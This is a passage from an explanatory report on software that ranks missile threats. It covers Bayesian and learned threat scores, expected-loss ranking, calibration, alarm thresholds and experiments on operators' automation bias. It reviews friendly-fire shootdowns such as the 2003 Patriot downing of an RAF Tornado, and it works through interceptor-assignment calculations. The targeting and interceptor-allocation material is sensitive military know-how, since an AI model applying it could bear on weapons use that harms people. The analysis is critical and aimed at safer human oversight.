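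*An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report from Australia's defence science agency, DST Group, examines a related method that also represents how much is unknown. For a drone, such a network might assign 40 percent of belief to "armed" and 10 percent to "unarmed", and leave 50 percent unassigned because the data support neither. The probability that the drone is armed then lies between 40 and 90 percent. An ordinary network might show 65 percent both for that drone and for one that several sensors had observed closely, so the operator could not tell the two cases apart. DST Group intended operators to consider the ranking alongside their own. The software still needed a graphical interface.

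### What a learned model learns from

Training examples for machine-learning models are as scarce for threat ranking as they are for identifying missiles. Taşdemir and Atan (2026), in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore gathered 223 targets from the results of 56 earlier studies and described each by 26 criteria, including distance, speed and altitude. The studies supplied only 1,552 of the 5,798 values required, so Taşdemir and Atan estimated the other 73 percent from similar targets.

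They then trained a neural network to reproduce a threat score for each target, which combined the original study's score with a weighted sum of the 26 criteria. The weights they list are exactly proportional to the number of studies that used each criterion. Distance from the air-defence system appears in 49 studies and whether the target has launched a missile appears in three, so distance counts about 16 times as much. The weights therefore measure how popular each criterion is among researchers, and few air-defence crews would agree that a missile launch matters so little. The scores also have no connection to what any real attacker went on to do.

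The network learned these scores well, with a mean squared error of 0.0025 on the test data, or a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in a demonstration with five aircraft, three scored 0.638, 0.632 and 0.628. The gaps are about a tenth of the typical error, so the order of these three means very little. A bomber ranked first more clearly, with a score of 0.730.

Taşdemir and Atan also asked 38 experts to rank 20 types of target by priority, and the experts disagreed widely. A model trained on averaged opinions will give the same answer whoever is on shift, which makes the ranking more consistent but not necessarily more correct. Taşdemir and Atan acknowledge that the network is a black box and that they have not fully tested it on the noisy, incomplete data of combat.

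Recordings of real raids would be better training material than simulations, but they may not show what every object was. When an interceptor destroys an object in space, nobody may ever find out whether it was a warhead or a good decoy. Simulated raids label every object correctly, but they include only attacks that their designers imagined.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Data needed | What an operator can inspect |
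|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Position, speed, course, restricted zones | A flag, or a score from 0 to 1 | Very little about the enemy | Every step |
| Fuzzy logic | The same measurements, turned into grades such as "near" | A grade from 0 to 1, which is not a probability | Rules and grades from experts | Which rules applied, and how strongly |
| Bayesian network | Sensor reports and intelligence | Probabilities | A probability for every link in the diagram | How each report changed the result |
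| Learned model | Any measurements that were in the training data | A score, which may or may not be a reliable probability | Many examples with known or agreed answers | The inputs and the score, but little of what happens in between |

A system can combine these methods, for example by using a neural network to identify the missile and a Bayesian network to estimate its target. Roux and van Vuuren wanted operators to choose which models to run and to overrule any score they disagreed with. They also advised developers against trying to replace or outperform the operator. Their reasoning was partly commercial, as they argued that operators are often set in their ways and that a product would sell only if its output confirmed what operators already thought. That is a poor reason to trust a ranking, because a tool that always agrees with the operator gives them no new information.

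### Ranking by expected loss

If the software can estimate probabilities, it can rank tracks by the damage they will do on average:

expected loss = P(real warhead) × P(it hits the asset) × value of the asset

The second probability applies only if the object is a warhead, and the formula assumes that a hit destroys the asset. If one missile threatens several assets, the software can add up the expected losses. The commander sets each asset's value, here on a scale where the most important asset is worth 100.

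| Track | P(real warhead) | P(it hits the asset) | Value of the asset | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 100 | 4.5 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 100 | 30 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.80 | 40 | 30.4 |

C is at the top of the list, just ahead of B. Suppose C is heading for an air base, and the commander lowers the base's value from 40 to 35 because half its aircraft have taken off. C's expected loss falls to 26.6 and B moves to the top, although the sensor data have not changed. An even smaller change would have been enough, because B overtakes C once the base is worth less than about 39.5, and probably no one can value an air base that precisely.

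An error in a probability can have the same effect. If B's warhead probability should have been 0.4 instead of 0.5, its expected loss is 24, and C belongs at the top whether the base is worth 40 or 35. With the base valued at 35, the software would have put the wrong track first. In practice B and C are tied, but a sorted list does not show this. A display could instead show a range of expected loss for each track, such as 24 to 36 for B if its warhead probability is between 0.4 and 0.6.

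A ranks last only because it has a 5 percent chance of hitting. That probability can rise steeply as more detections come in, as it did in the earlier example of a missile heading for a city. If it reaches 34 percent, A's expected loss is 30.6 and A ranks above both others. The software therefore has to recalculate the ranking with every update.

B and C have almost the same average loss, but B has a 30 percent chance of destroying an asset worth 100, while C has a 76 percent chance of destroying one worth 40. A commander who cannot do without the more valuable asset might reasonably deal with B first. Chance, Vogl and Layne (2018) studied a similar problem, where to place sensors before a raid, in *Sensor Placement Analysis for Defense Against Uncertain Raids of Ballistic Threats*. They argued that planning for the worst case is too pessimistic, and that the full range of outcomes with their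 probabilities better shows how much depends on the enemy's behaviour. In their simulations, the best position for a sensor moved when they changed only the assumed odds of the enemy aiming at each target.

The values assigned to assets deserve as much scrutiny as the probabilities. Roux and van Vuuren write that an asset's priority depends on its importance to the mission, how easily crews can repair it and how vulnerable it is. If designers also include a probability that a hit destroys the asset, they will count its vulnerability twice. When one missile is heading for a runway and another for a block of flats, somebody has to assign a value to the lives of the people in the flats, and they cannot get that value from more training data.

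The formula also leaves out time to impact. C might land in two minutes and B in eight, and that difference matters to a battery's choice of target, but a ranking by expected loss would show the two as almost equal.

### Calibration

Expected losses are only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute them. Those probabilities are calibrated if they match how often threats occur, so about 70 percent of the tracks scored 70 percent should turn out to be threats. Evaluators can check this with a reliability table. The table below uses 200 hypothetical tracks from trials in which evaluators later established what each object was.

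| Stated probability of a warhead | Tracks | Real warheads | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | 40 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |

The tracks are in the right order, since a higher score always means a larger share of warheads, but every score is too high. The stated probabilities add up to 102 warheads, and there were only 78. Each row has 40 tracks, so luck could easily change one of the middle shares by 7 or 8 percentage points. Luck is unlikely to explain a total that is 24 too high if the tracks are independent. But tracks from the same raid often share errors, so evaluators need data from many raids as well as many tracks.

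These errors can change the ranking by expected loss. If C's air base is worth 35, the stated probabilities give an expected loss of 30 for B and 26.6 for C, so B ranks first. According to the table, however, a score of 0.50 corresponds to an actual probability of 0.35, and a score of 0.95 to 0.85. With those figures, the expected loss is 21 for B and 23.8 for C, so C should rank first. The software correctly scored C as more likely than B to be a warhead, but expected loss also depends on how large the difference in probability is.

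The software can correct this without retraining by looking up each score in the table and displaying the actual share instead. This works only while the mix of warheads and decoys stays close to the mix in the trials.

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, sums up the errors in one number:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

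Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the object was a warhead and 0 if it was not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply: a warhead with a stated probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total before averaging, while a decoy with the same probability adds 0.81. The correction improves the Brier score for the 200 tracks from 0.172 to 0.156.

A good Brier score requires both calibration and the ability to tell objects apart. Software that gave every track a probability of 0.39, the overall share of warheads in the trials, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking, and its Brier score would be 0.238. Evaluators learn more from the reliability table and the Brier score together than from either alone. DIU could reasonably require bidders for its Synthesis Engine to provide a reliability table.

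### Anomaly scores and harm to the mission

Some tools rank alerts by an anomaly score, which measures how far a reading is from normal, often in standard deviations. Suppose a familiar missile type burns for 65 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A missile that burns for 90 seconds is more than six standard deviations from the average, so it would go to the top of the list even if it were going to fall in the sea. A missile heading for a crowded air base would be near the bottom if it burned for 66 seconds.

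An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, argues that ranking by anomaly score is nearly the opposite of what military operations need. It recommends considering both how strong the signal is and how much the affected function matters to the mission. Ranking by anomaly score is dangerous when a weak signal concerns something important, because the alert ends up at the bottom of the list. The argument is sound, but the article offers no evidence for its claim that almost every system in service ranks alerts this way. Its main example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017 after the helmsman failed to realise that steering control had moved to another station. Investigators found that the design of the controls had made such errors more likely. The accident shows that a crew can miss information already in the system,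 but it is little help in deciding how to rank alerts.

More usefully, The Cove's article points out that the importance of an asset or a sensor changes during an operation. A radar may be one of several covering an area, but if the others fail, the whole defence depends on it. If designers fix the weights in advance, the ranking will be right only for the phase they had in mind. The article therefore recommends that operators and engineers who know the equipment set the weights, and that each alert show the basis for its rank so that an operator can overrule it. In the three-track example, the alert for C would show that its air base counts as 40, who last changed that value, and when.

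Anomaly scores are still useful in missile warning. A burn time that fits no known type may be the first sign of a new missile, and an unusual reading may mean a sensor is failing. Both deserve a closer look, but a crew with seconds per track would probably do better to keep these alerts on a separate list.

### Where to set the alarm threshold

A crew using the ranking also has to decide how high a probability must be before it sends a warning. The next table shows what happens at four thresholds for the 200 imaginary tracks from the trials.

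| Send an alert if the stated probability is at least | Alerts | Correct alerts | False alerts | Warheads missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 34 | 6 | 44 |
| 0.70 | 80 | 56 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.50 | 120 | 70 | 50 | 8 |
| 0.30 | 160 | 76 | 84 | 2 |

Engineers can produce this table, but the choice of row depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed warning does harm M and a false one does harm F, sending the alert has the lower expected harm when the probability exceeds F / (F + M). When a missed warning is 99 times as harmful as a false one, the threshold is 1 percent. When the two are equally harmful, it is 50 percent, and when a false warning is 99 times as harmful, it is 99 percent. The threshold is therefore a policy choice. The formula works only with calibrated probabilities.

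A September 2011 instruction on missile warning shows how this choice was made by US Strategic Command, which is responsible for America's nuclear forces. The command released a redacted version in 2018. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, notes that the command may have replaced the instruction since, so it is evidence of the command's reasoning in 2011 and may not describe current practice.

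The instruction sets different standards for theatre warning, which protects forces in a region, and strategic warning, which concerns a possible nuclear attack on the United States. Theatre missiles arrive so quickly that commanders adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, in which crews report as fast as they can and accept "the increased likelihood of false event reports". Strategic warning must be both timely and unambiguous, because a president might use it to decide on a nuclear response. Strategic crews look for evidence from both infrared satellites and radars before they treat an attack as confirmed. This takes time, because the radars detect a missile later than the satellites do.

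Neither standard removes false reports. According to the instruction, crews can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never bring it to zero. It defines a false report as one that did not meet the criteria for release or described an event that never happened, and requires the crew to cancel it immediately. If an operator fails to report a missile that meets the criteria, the instruction calls this a "mission failure", which suggests that theatre commanders feared missed missiles more than false reports.

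The procedure for sending reports also changes with the political situation. In peacetime, an operator in the theatre warning system must take two separate actions to release a message, such as pressing the release button twice. During a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The second action guards against accidental releases but does not check whether the report is right. It also differs from the two-person check of April 2024, in which a second operator looked at the data.

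Hayes points out that the same satellites and ground stations supply both kinds of warning. A learned model that scored their data would therefore feed both, and each would need its own threshold. Suppose the model gives a 30 percent probability that a faint track is a missile. That is high enough to sound the alarm at a base with four minutes to take cover, but far too low to tell a president that a nuclear attack has begun.

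## How operators read and misread the outputs

The operator sees each track that crosses the alarm threshold as a line on a ranked list, with a score and perhaps a short explanation. Operators can trust this output too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. Under-trust is the dismissal of correct output, often because the tool has raised false alarms before. Measures that reduce one error can increase the other.

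### What the operator has to judge

An operator can improve on a score by combining it with evidence the software did not have. Suppose the tool gives a track a 70 percent chance of being a warhead and a 30 percent chance of being an empty rocket stage, and an allied radar crew reports by phone that the object is tumbling. If an empty stage is five times as likely as a warhead to tumble like that, the odds of a warhead fall from 7:3 to 7:15, and the probability falls to 32 percent.

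That correction is right only if the tool had not already used the allied radar's data. If it had, the operator counts the same evidence twice and demotes a track whose 70 percent was correct. The record of source data that DIU wants with each alert would help if an operator can read it in a few seconds.

The operator also has to notice threats that are missing from the list or ranked too low. If the tracker has merged two objects into one, the second does not appear on the list, and a missile that a filter has marked as a false alarm may be at the bottom. Comparing the number of tracks with the number of launches reveals some of these errors. If the satellites registered 40 launches and the list has 37 tracks, three missiles may have failed soon after launch, or the software may have lost them. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because the automation raised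 no alert, and an error of commission when a person acts on a wrong alert.

Operators may find it difficult to decide when to overrule the tool. Suppose the tool labels 90 percent of objects correctly and an operator working alone labels 75 percent correctly. If there are only two possible labels and the tool's errors are independent of the operator's, the two will disagree on about 30 percent of the objects, and the tool will be right in three-quarters of those cases. An operator who overruled the tool at every disagreement would reduce the accuracy of the final labels from 90 to 75 percent, while one who never overruled it would leave accuracy at 90 percent. The operator therefore needs a specific reason to overrule the tool, such as a failed sensor or a report that the tool has not received.

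### How many seconds each alert gets

In the earlier example of 100 missiles, the warning crews had six minutes, which gives five operators 1,800 seconds of working time between them. Suppose a proper check takes 20 seconds, enough to read the score, look at the track on a map and compare it with a second sensor. The next table applies these figures to three of the alarm thresholds from the 200 imaginary tracks, as if all the alerts came from one raid.

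| Stated probability needed for an alert | Alerts | Operator-seconds per alert | Share checked by one person | Share checked by two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 45 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 80 | 22.5 | 100% | 56% |
| 0.30 | 160 | 11 | 56% | 28% |

In that example, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.30 reduces missed warheads from 22 to 2, but it also leaves the crew with time to check only about half of the alerts, or about a quarter if two people have to check each one. The crew must then pass the rest on unchecked or hold them until the warning is useless.

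The list also changes while people are reading it. If the software recalculates the ranking every five seconds, it does so four times during a 20-second check, and the track an operator is examining may no longer be near the top by the end.

A crew can save time by skipping checks that could not change what it does. If a track with a 98 percent score is heading for a city, the crew will issue a warning whatever the operator finds in a 20-second check. That time is better spent on a track close to the threshold, or on a near tie between two tracks when the crew can deal with only one. But this rule also leaves the tool's errors unchecked when its scores are very high or very low.

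### What the reliance experiments found

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested something close to a ranked list in their 2007 paper *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One aid only organised the relevant information. Three others recommended decisions, in forms ranging from a list of options to a single choice. The aids were right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

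In an experiment with 18 people, participants decided faster with an aid that worked than with no aid. When an aid with 80 percent reliability was wrong, they made more mistakes if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. This is probably because people who have to work out the answer themselves are already looking at the evidence, and so are more likely to notice a problem. At 60 percent reliability, errors by either kind of aid hurt performance. Because the sample was small, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

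*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a much larger study, tested whether people change their minds when given advice. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants first practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch.

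People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated probability of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Harder rounds also made people about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice.

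Switching does not necessarily show automation bias. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so some people switched from a wrong answer to a correct one. Participants had also correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from an aid that has supposedly been tested extensively. The results help show who listens to AI, but they are a poor guide to how often a trained operator would accept a wrong label.

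In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin came closer to that question by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. Their main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

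| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in the main comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI advice was correct | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the third row understate the risk because the advice was wrong in only about half of the trials. In those trials, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

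The paper treats the last row of the table as a measure of algorithm aversion, its term for rejecting correct advice, and concludes that this was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That is doubtful, because the table seems to include every trial with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 such trials, close to the 516 in the table. A cadet who kept a correct first answer would count as having rejected correct advice, even if the AI had agreed with it. The true rate of under-trust could therefore be much lower than 44 percent.

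The difference in automation bias is better supported, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches cadets about AI, and they were more cautious about it than the public. More members of the public agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. But the academy also selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is little to compare them with.

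Lyell and Coiera reported in a review that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If a tool mislabels one track in 100, an operator who handles 500 tracks in training will encounter only about five mistakes, and may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. Better software could therefore leave operators less prepared for the remaining errors, though it could still be safer overall because there would be fewer errors to catch.

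### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing two British airmen and an American pilot. In a third incident, described in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

The Royal Air Force investigated the first shootdown in detail, and the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the second of a pair of Tornados was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet.

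A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight towards the battery. The crew used IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed. The missile hit the Tornado and killed both men aboard instantly.

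The RAF's Board of Inquiry listed eight contributory factors.

| Factor | What the Board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the known threat from Iraq |
| Rules of engagement | They were not strong enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
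| Operating alone | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about, most likely a power failure |
| Routes and airspace control | The flight procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach |
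| Orders and instructions | The guidance for flying without IFF was misleading |

US Central Command held its own inquiry, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF, and found no negligence (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British Board agreed that a reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the shootdown, but it also blamed the software and the training. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Hansard, 2004).

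The Patriot software had already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile when it chose the symbol. When the crew then asked for a reply and got none, they learned little new. The check probably felt like independent confirmation, and the screen gave the crew no obvious reason to suspect that they were counting the same evidence twice, as in the example of the tumbling object.

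The Board also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was clearly right in hindsight, but the crew believed a missile was about to hit its radar and had been trained not to risk waiting.

A probability would have been more useful to the crew than a symbol. Suppose friendly aircraft make 20,000 flights past the batteries, the software mistakes one in 5,000 for an anti-radiation missile, and the enemy fires one real missile, which the software labels correctly. Five missile symbols will appear, and only one will be correct. Each symbol then has a 20 percent chance of being right, even though the software mislabels only 0.02 percent of friendly flights. If losing the battery would be as bad as killing a friendly aircrew, the formula from the previous section gives a threshold of 50 percent, so the crew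 should hold its fire and look for more evidence. These figures are invented, but any air force that flies many missions against an enemy with few missiles will face a similar problem.

The second shootdown came in April, when Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. The Tornado case involved a single crew without a proper link to its headquarters, but having people at three sites involved in April did not prevent the mistake.

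According to the newsletter Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, the military responded by barring Patriot crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic mode and telling pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF. In the British account, the Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, so a ban on automatic firing would not have prevented that shootdown. Loading the Mode 1 codes might have prevented it, if the fault in the Tornado had left its unencrypted IFF working.

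### Friendly fire since then

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members ejected safely (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed. These causes resemble several of the factors in the Tornado shoot-down more than 20 years earlier.

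The war with Iran brought at least one more case. In March 2026, Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Blick's *Plusieurs F-15 américains abattus par erreur au Koweït* reports that three jets crashed, that all six crew members ejected safely and that Central Command was investigating the cause. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists the three losses as friendly fire. Neither account gives an official explanation of why the Kuwaitis mistook the jets for enemies, so it is too early to blame software or an operator's trust in it.

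The US military was also investigating whether friendly fire brought down an F-16 whose pilot ejected near the coast of Oman, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter*. The investigation was still open at the time of that report, so the case cannot yet be counted as friendly fire.

### When operators ignore a correct alert

Crews can also go wrong by trusting a tool too little. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. More routinely, people lose trust in a tool after a run of false alarms and respond slowly to the next alert or not at all.

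In the earlier raid with ten warheads and 190 decoys, the classifier flagged an average of 9.5 warheads and 19 decoys. Suppose the operators learn that only a third of the flags are right, so they act on only a third of them. If they cannot tell which flags are correct, they will act on about three of the ten warheads, even though the classifier flagged nearly all of them. Acting on every flag would mean responding to 9.5 warheads on average, along with 19 decoys. That is probably worthwhile if the response is to send people to shelter, but much harder to justify if it is to fire an interceptor.

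False alarms and misses affect operators differently. After many false alarms, an operator may hesitate when an alert appears. After several misses, the operator has to keep watching the raw data even when there is no alert. Some experiments have found false alarms more damaging, but the evidence is mixed. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, and that their performance fell when the aid was imperfect. An aid that missed conflicts seemed to do more harm than one that raised false alarms, but the difference was marginal.

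The threshold formula in the previous section leaves this effect out because it treats each alert separately. Suppose a missed warning is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1 percent. Suppose also that each false alarm makes people 0.1 percentage points less likely to respond to each of the next 50 real alerts. The extra harm from one false alarm is then 50 × 0.001 × 99, or about five times the harm of the false alarm itself. Including it raises the threshold to nearly 6 percent. Nobody knows the size of this effect in a missile raid, but a commander who sets the threshold very low is assuming that it is small.

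### Telling operators how reliable the tool is

Operators should be better able to decide when to trust a tool if they know how often it is wrong. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). Participants in a simulation decided whether to shoot at soldiers, using an aid that marked each one "friend" or "unknown". As with IFF, an "unknown" could be an enemy or a friend whose equipment had not replied. Participants who knew how reliable the "unknown" answers were relied on them more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience.

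This is good evidence for stating reliability, at least when the figure is correct and conditions stay the same. Conditions may change during a raid. As in the earlier decoy example, an on-screen label of "70 percent reliable" would mislead the crew as soon as the attacker released more decoys. The display would need to update the figure from the estimated mix of objects and show that this estimate is uncertain.

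The West Point experiment also shows how easily a general assurance affects people. Cadets switched their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-adjusted trust. But the adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right, because the experimenters had chosen at random whether each recommendation was correct. The cadets had no way to know that, so their response was sensible. An operator who reads a manufacturer's claim of "extensive testing" is in much the same position, which is a good reason to display measured error rates instead.

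A screen can display uncertainty about an individual track in several ways. For the Tornado, it could have shown "anti-radiation missile, 20 percent; friendly aircraft without IFF, 80 percent". It could also have shown a range, such as 10 to 40 percent, if the software had little data to go on. A range shows the operator that the figure may soon change, but it takes longer to read, and the crew still needs a rule for what to do when the range includes the threshold.

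Research by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, suggests that explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the same research, the most effective designs make users examine the output critically and verify it independently. In the Tornado case, the explanation "flight profile matches an anti-radiation missile; no IFF reply" would have been accurate but might have made the crew more confident. A more useful explanation would have added "a friendly aircraft with broken IFF could look the same".

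### Second checks, failure training and raw data

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures. The most familiar procedure is a check by a second person, which the warning crews used in April 2024. Suppose each operator would accept a wrong label half the time. Both will accept it 25 percent of the time if their judgements are independent, but 45 percent of the time if the second operator agrees with nine out of ten of the first one's mistakes. In that case, the second check does little to reduce errors.

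Operators who look at the same symbol are likely to make the same mistake. The F/A-18 case shows that people can agree and still be wrong, even when they are at different sites. A second operator would add more by examining a different sensor, ideally before seeing the software's label. But in the earlier table, two-person checks halved the number of alerts the crew could examine, so crews may do better to reserve them for alerts where a mistake would be especially serious.

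Training crews on a tool's failures has obvious appeal after the Tornado inquiry, which criticised training that had focused on generic threats and not on false alarms. But an inquiry cannot show that different training would have saved the aircraft. The West Point results are encouraging, although they compare people who differ in many ways besides their training. A stronger test would randomly assign crews to ordinary training or to exercises in which the tool sometimes makes convincing mistakes, then give both groups the same simulated raid. The evaluators should count the correct alerts each group rejects as well as the wrong ones it accepts, because a crew that has practised on too many failures may start to doubt every alert. If a third of the alerts in an exercise are wrong but only 1 percent are wrong in service, the crew will have learned to distrust the tool more than it should.

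Based on their experiment, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman recommended showing operators the raw data when designers cannot guarantee that a tool's decisions are fully reliable. This helps only if the data contain the information the operator lacks. The Patriot crew's own radar showed an object coming towards it without an IFF reply, and more detail from that radar might not have been enough to identify the object in a minute. The RAF Board thought that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if it could have seen the wider air picture, which was available at its battalion headquarters. A working data link would probably have helped that crew more than a better display.

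## From ranking to firing: assigning interceptors and approving shots

A threat ranking shows which tracks matter most, but choosing shots also depends on how many interceptors the crew has, how often they hit, which tracks each launcher can reach and what the enemy may send next. Weapon assignment uses all of this to plan which interceptors to fire at which tracks. A person or a rule then has to approve the shots.

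### From expected loss to a firing plan

The usual aim is to minimise the expected loss that remains after the defenders have fired. For each track, this is the expected loss from the ranking times the probability that every interceptor misses:

remaining loss = sum over all tracks of L × (1 − p)ⁿ

Here L is the track's expected loss with no defence, p is the probability that one interceptor destroys it, and n is the number of interceptors the crew fires at it. The formula assumes that all the interceptors are alike and that each hits or misses independently of the others.

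In the earlier ranking, track C had an expected loss of 30.4, B had 30 and A had 4.5. Suppose the crew has three interceptors, each with a hit probability of 0.8. Working down the list and firing one at each track leaves an expected loss of 64.9 × 0.2, or about 13.0. Firing two at C and one at B leaves 1.2 + 6 + 4.5, or about 11.7. The next table shows why the second plan is better even though no interceptor is fired at A.

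| Shot | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|
| First at C | 24.3 |
| First at B | 24.0 |
| Second at C | 4.9 |
| Second at B | 4.8 |
| First at A | 3.6 |
| Third at C | 1.0 |

Each extra shot at a track saves only a fifth as much as the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones miss. When the interceptors are identical, the best plan is to keep taking the largest saving left in the table. Track A therefore gets an interceptor only if the crew has at least five. The second shots at C and B save almost the same amount, and the difference is much smaller than the likely error in the probabilities.

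The plan can go out of date quickly. Software can recalculate the ranking every few seconds, but it cannot call back an interceptor that the crew has fired. Suppose new detections raise A's expected loss to 30.6, as in the earlier example. The remaining loss is then 37.8 if the crew has already fired its third interceptor at C, but 18.2 if it has kept that interceptor and now fires it at A.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

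The greedy method, which always takes the largest immediate reduction in expected loss, can fail when launchers differ in position, range and type of interceptor, as real ones do. Suppose two launchers have one interceptor each. The first can reach track B or C and hits 80 percent of the time, while the second can reach only C and hits 70 percent of the time. The greedy method sends the first interceptor to C. The second can then only go to C as well, which leaves B undefended and a total expected loss of 31.8 from the two tracks. Sending the first interceptor to B and the second to C would reduce that loss to 15.1.

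A greedy method is guaranteed to achieve at least half of the best possible reduction in a problem of this kind, and here it achieves 63 percent. Greedy methods are attractive because they run in a fraction of a second and an operator can follow each step.

A large raid has too many possible plans to check them all. With 20 different interceptors and 10 tracks, the crew can send each interceptor to any track or hold it back, which gives 11²⁰ plans, or about 7 × 10²⁰. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than 20,000 years. Exact methods avoid most of this work by discarding groups of plans that cannot beat the best one found so far. They can solve many fairly large cases, but no known method is fast in every case, and a crew needs an answer within seconds.

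Later waves make the problem much harder, because an interceptor fired now is not available for them. In the three-track example, a second shot at C saves 4.9. If the crew holds that interceptor and another track as dangerous as B appears when it has no others left, the shot saves 24. Holding it is therefore better if the chance of such a track is above about 20 percent (4.9 / 24). A ranking of the current tracks does not include that probability, which has to come from intelligence about the enemy's remaining missiles and habits.

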